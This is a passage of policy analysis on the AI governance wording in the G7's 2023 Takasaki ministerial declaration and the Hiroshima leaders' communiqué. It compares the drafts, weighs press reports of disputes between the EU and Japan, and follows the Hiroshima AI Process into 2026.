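Other reporters confirm parts of the account. The Japan Times (2023) described a draft on 19 April that included an "action plan on AI governance", but its story came too early to cover a dispute over the final wording. On the last day of the meeting, Sekiguchi (2023) reported in *G7 digital leaders agree to examine cross-border data transfers*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the ministers had discussed "the need for shared standards for evaluating risk". This supports the Yomiuri's account of what they discussed, but not its account of who objected. The Spokesman-Review,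 an American newspaper, described the adopted plan as an attempt to align international standards for technology and risk assessment, and did not mention that anything had been dropped.

The European resistance is believable because it fits the state of the AI Act that spring, but a reporter might have guessed at it for the same reason. The ending, in which Japan finds the right word, is a little too neat. By Nishigata's account, the G7 working group had already been concentrating on interoperability, so Japan probably reused a word from the group's papers.

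### The text the ministers adopted

The declaration has ten paragraphs on AI, and two phrases in them look like compromises. In one, the G7 ministers wrote that tools for trustworthy AI "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". "Comparable" is weaker than "common", because a common standard would require two laboratories measuring a program's error rate to run the same test. They could use different sets of job applications and still produce comparable results, as long as each published its method so that a regulator could work out how the figures relate. "Can allow for" weakens the sentence further, since it commits nobody to making the comparison.

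The ministers also accepted that "policy instruments" for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". They put this in the same sentence as their support for interoperability, which made it harder for a government to quote one without the other. Further down, they wrote that AI policies should be sensitive to "geographic, sectoral and ethical aspects", which gave each member another reason to keep its own rules.

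Habuka correctly concluded in his CSIS commentary that the G7 had not tried to harmonise its members' approaches, but he misquoted the G7 as declaring that the "common vision and goal" may vary. In both texts the goal is common, and only the ways of reaching it vary.

*G7 should adopt risk-based AI regulation, ministers say* (2023), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, led with the ministers' agreement on "risk-based" regulation, a term that each government could define for itself. Three weeks later, the leaders left the ministers' sentence about it out of their own statement.

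### Did the action plan change its name?

The ministers adopted a plan "for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". A one-page summary by Japan's Cabinet Office gives the plan a different English title, ending "between AI governance frameworks". If that was the draft title, negotiators had shifted the focus of interoperability from governments' rules to tools such as audits and risk assessments. A government that wanted to protect its own rules would have welcomed the change.

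The summary includes the communications minister's comments from the closing press conference, so it was written after the meeting and is not itself a draft. But the official who wrote it most likely copied its English title from an earlier English draft. The rest of the page is in Japanese, yet the English title matches the adopted one word for word until the last few words. An official translating the Japanese title afresh would have been unlikely to choose the same wording, and would have had no reason to add "frameworks", which the Japanese title lacks.

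Japanese officials kept using the "governance" name. They put it at the top of the Japanese translation of the plan, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used a close variant in an English white paper. But the ministry's press release on the day of adoption, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), uses the "tools" title. Perhaps some officials kept the name they were used to.

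If the plan's title did change, its content changed much less. The G7's action plan (2023) still refers to "interoperability across AI governance frameworks" in its second paragraph. The ministers' list of tools in the declaration begins with "regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks", so even a law counts as a tool. The plan is modest under either name. The members would raise awareness of work on standards, help people take part in it, encourage adoption of the results and "endeavor" to promote dialogue through a workshop or round table.

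### What the leaders changed

Paragraph 38 repeats the Takasaki declaration's list of topics for talks on generative AI almost word for word, along with its requests to the OECD and GPAI. The drafters plainly worked from the declaration, so where the two texts differ, somebody must have edited the ministers' wording.

| Subject | Takasaki declaration, 30 April | Leaders' communiqué, paragraph 38, 20 May |
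|---|---|---|
| National differences | "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" may vary | "approaches and policy instruments" may vary |
| How standards are written | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| Standards and law | No equivalent | Standards work "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| Testing AI systems | "comparable assessment and evaluation" | Left out |
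| Type of regulation | "risk-based and forward-looking" | Left out |
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Talks on generative AI | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | The Hiroshima AI Process, with a date of "the end of this year" |

The EU had the most to gain from "respectful of legally binding frameworks". It was closer than any other member to having such a framework for AI, and it could point to the phrase if anyone later cited an international standard as a reason to relax the AI Act. Canada, with a bill before its parliament, could do the same. Japan, the United States and Britain could easily accept the phrase, since it does not oblige anyone to pass a law.

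Habuka pointed out in the CSIS commentary that the G7 had not explicitly addressed the link between regulations and standards. A company might fully meet an ISO standard and still not know whether a European regulator would accept that as proof of compliance, or a court as a defence.

Dropping "private sector-led" suited the EU as well. The European Commission often asks European standards bodies to write the standards that support EU laws, so public authorities start the process even though industry experts do much of the writing. American policy has long favoured industry-led standards, so the change was mostly a loss for the United States. The loss was small, because companies would still supply many of the experts whatever the G7 called the process.

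The removal of "like-minded" is harder to explain. The leaders may have thought their approaches had less in common than the word implied, or an official may just have edited the sentence for consistency, since approaches that vary are not obviously like-minded.

Omissions are weaker evidence than additions. The ministers had ten paragraphs for AI, while the leaders fitted AI, the metaverse, quantum technology and digital trade into one, so they had to cut a lot. "Comparable assessment" may have disappeared because the Europeans still disliked it, or because officials tend to cut that kind of detail first. The omitted "risk-based" sentence also called for "an open and enabling environment" for AI development, which Japan and the United States would have wanted to keep. But the leaders welcomed the ministers' action plan in the same paragraph, and nothing they wrote contradicted the omitted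 sentence.

Japan did well on timing, since it now had a named process with a date. This may not have been a defeat for the EU, even if it had wanted talks on AI rules to be a long-term goal, because the leaders did not ask the ministers for common rules and the Europeans were also in a hurry. "Now everyone has AI at their fingertips," Vestager said at Takasaki, according to Asia News Network.

The changes are consistent with a trade in which the EU got words that protected its law and Japan got its process and its date. But no known account records which government asked for any of them, or that one was made in exchange for another.

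Even the date is ambiguous in English. The leaders told ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean setting it up or holding the talks by then. According to the Japanese government's translation of paragraph 38, the ministers were to set up the process within the year, but according to Japan's summary of the leaders' discussion, they were to report results by then. The ministers in effect followed the stricter reading and approved a full package on 1 December.

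### Lunch on 19 May

The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch on the first day of the summit. According to Japan's official summary, the session began at about 1.45 p.m., lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy and trade. The leaders agreed that generative AI and immersive technologies needed governance in line with G7 values, and that ministers should quickly start discussing generative AI. Kishida then asked for help with a different project, an international framework to promote the free flow of data between countries, and said Japan would contribute funds.

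The summary mentions no disagreement about AI, but the host wrote it. Dawn reported that the leaders acknowledged their differences on regulation while agreeing to create the ministerial forum. The leaders had 80 minutes to cover three large subjects, so they are unlikely to have argued over the phrase "private sector-led". Officials had probably settled most of paragraph 38 beforehand, and Kishida had been using the name "Hiroshima AI Process" since 15 May.

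Chizuru Suga, an official at Japan's economy ministry, looked back on the episode at a Japan Economic Foundation round table in April 2024. She said the communications ministry's earlier work on AI had helped Japan win other countries' trust in "presiding over sensitive discussions". She did not explain why the discussions were sensitive, beyond saying that "each country has its own political agenda".

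### Ordinary drafting habits

Phrases like "may vary" are common in G7 texts, so this one may be less significant than it looks. At Takasaki, the G7 ministers also recognised "our varied approaches to data governance" in a passage on moving data across borders. In paragraph 39 of the communiqué, on data, the leaders preserved "governments' ability to address legitimate public interest". On energy, they accepted that countries would take various pathways to net zero emissions. They even included such a phrase when they promised to explore options for channelling International Monetary Fund reserve assets through development banks "while respecting national legal frameworks".

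An official could therefore have written "may vary" into a paragraph on AI out of habit rather than to settle a disagreement, so the phrase cannot confirm the Yomiuri's story. "Respectful of legally binding frameworks" is somewhat better evidence, because someone added it between April and May and attached it to standards, a subject on which the ministers had reportedly just had trouble agreeing. Still, the passage on reserve assets shows that G7 drafters use similar words when no one is arguing about AI.

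The leaders sometimes rewrote their ministers' language because a member wanted it. In April, after disputes between Japan and European countries, the G7 climate ministers had agreed that investment in gas "can be appropriate" to make up for lost Russian energy. The leaders changed the wording in Hiroshima. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Germany had eventually drafted the new version. There seems to have been no comparable leak about paragraph 38, perhaps because much less money depended on it.

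The Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries, published its recommendations on 25 April, four days before the Takasaki meeting. DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 Joint Statement* (2023) asked for "industry-led" international standards, especially through ISO and its sister body the IEC, and for work on generative AI through GPAI. The ministers' text contains both ideas. The Tech7 also wanted common "governance approaches, and safeguards" and cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, but it got neither. In its section on AI, the Tech7 used interoperability to mean that different technical systems should work together, while the ministers were mainly concerned with governments' rules.

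The leaders then removed "private sector-led", the phrase closest to what the Tech7 had asked for. They did support procedures that advance "transparency, openness, fair processes, impartiality". This wording resembles the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, and the Tech7 had wanted standards work to follow WTO rules. None of this shows that the trade associations influenced the text. Their statement came out after the Yomiuri had seen the drafts, and such phrases had circulated among trade and standards officials for years.

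### After Hiroshima

The compromise has lasted, largely because no member has had to choose between a law and a voluntary code. On 30 October 2023 the G7's leaders (2023) welcomed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven voluntary actions, while the EU kept negotiating the AI Act. G7 ministers repeated the Takasaki wording on interoperability that December (G7, 2023). In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly explain how they apply the code. Teramura and Iida listed 20 participants by that July, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a South Korean preparatory school. The total was still only 25 by May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by CAIDP, an American policy group that wants the code turned into enforceable law. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended a revision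 of the questionnaire and recognised the process as an important platform, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Negotiators were planning no joint communiqué for the leaders' summit at Evian that June. Work on interoperability was still unfinished, and the Japanese ministry's outline of a 2026 action plan includes a study of how the questionnaire fits with national rules, which the ministry will conduct with a Singaporean agency and the preparatory school.
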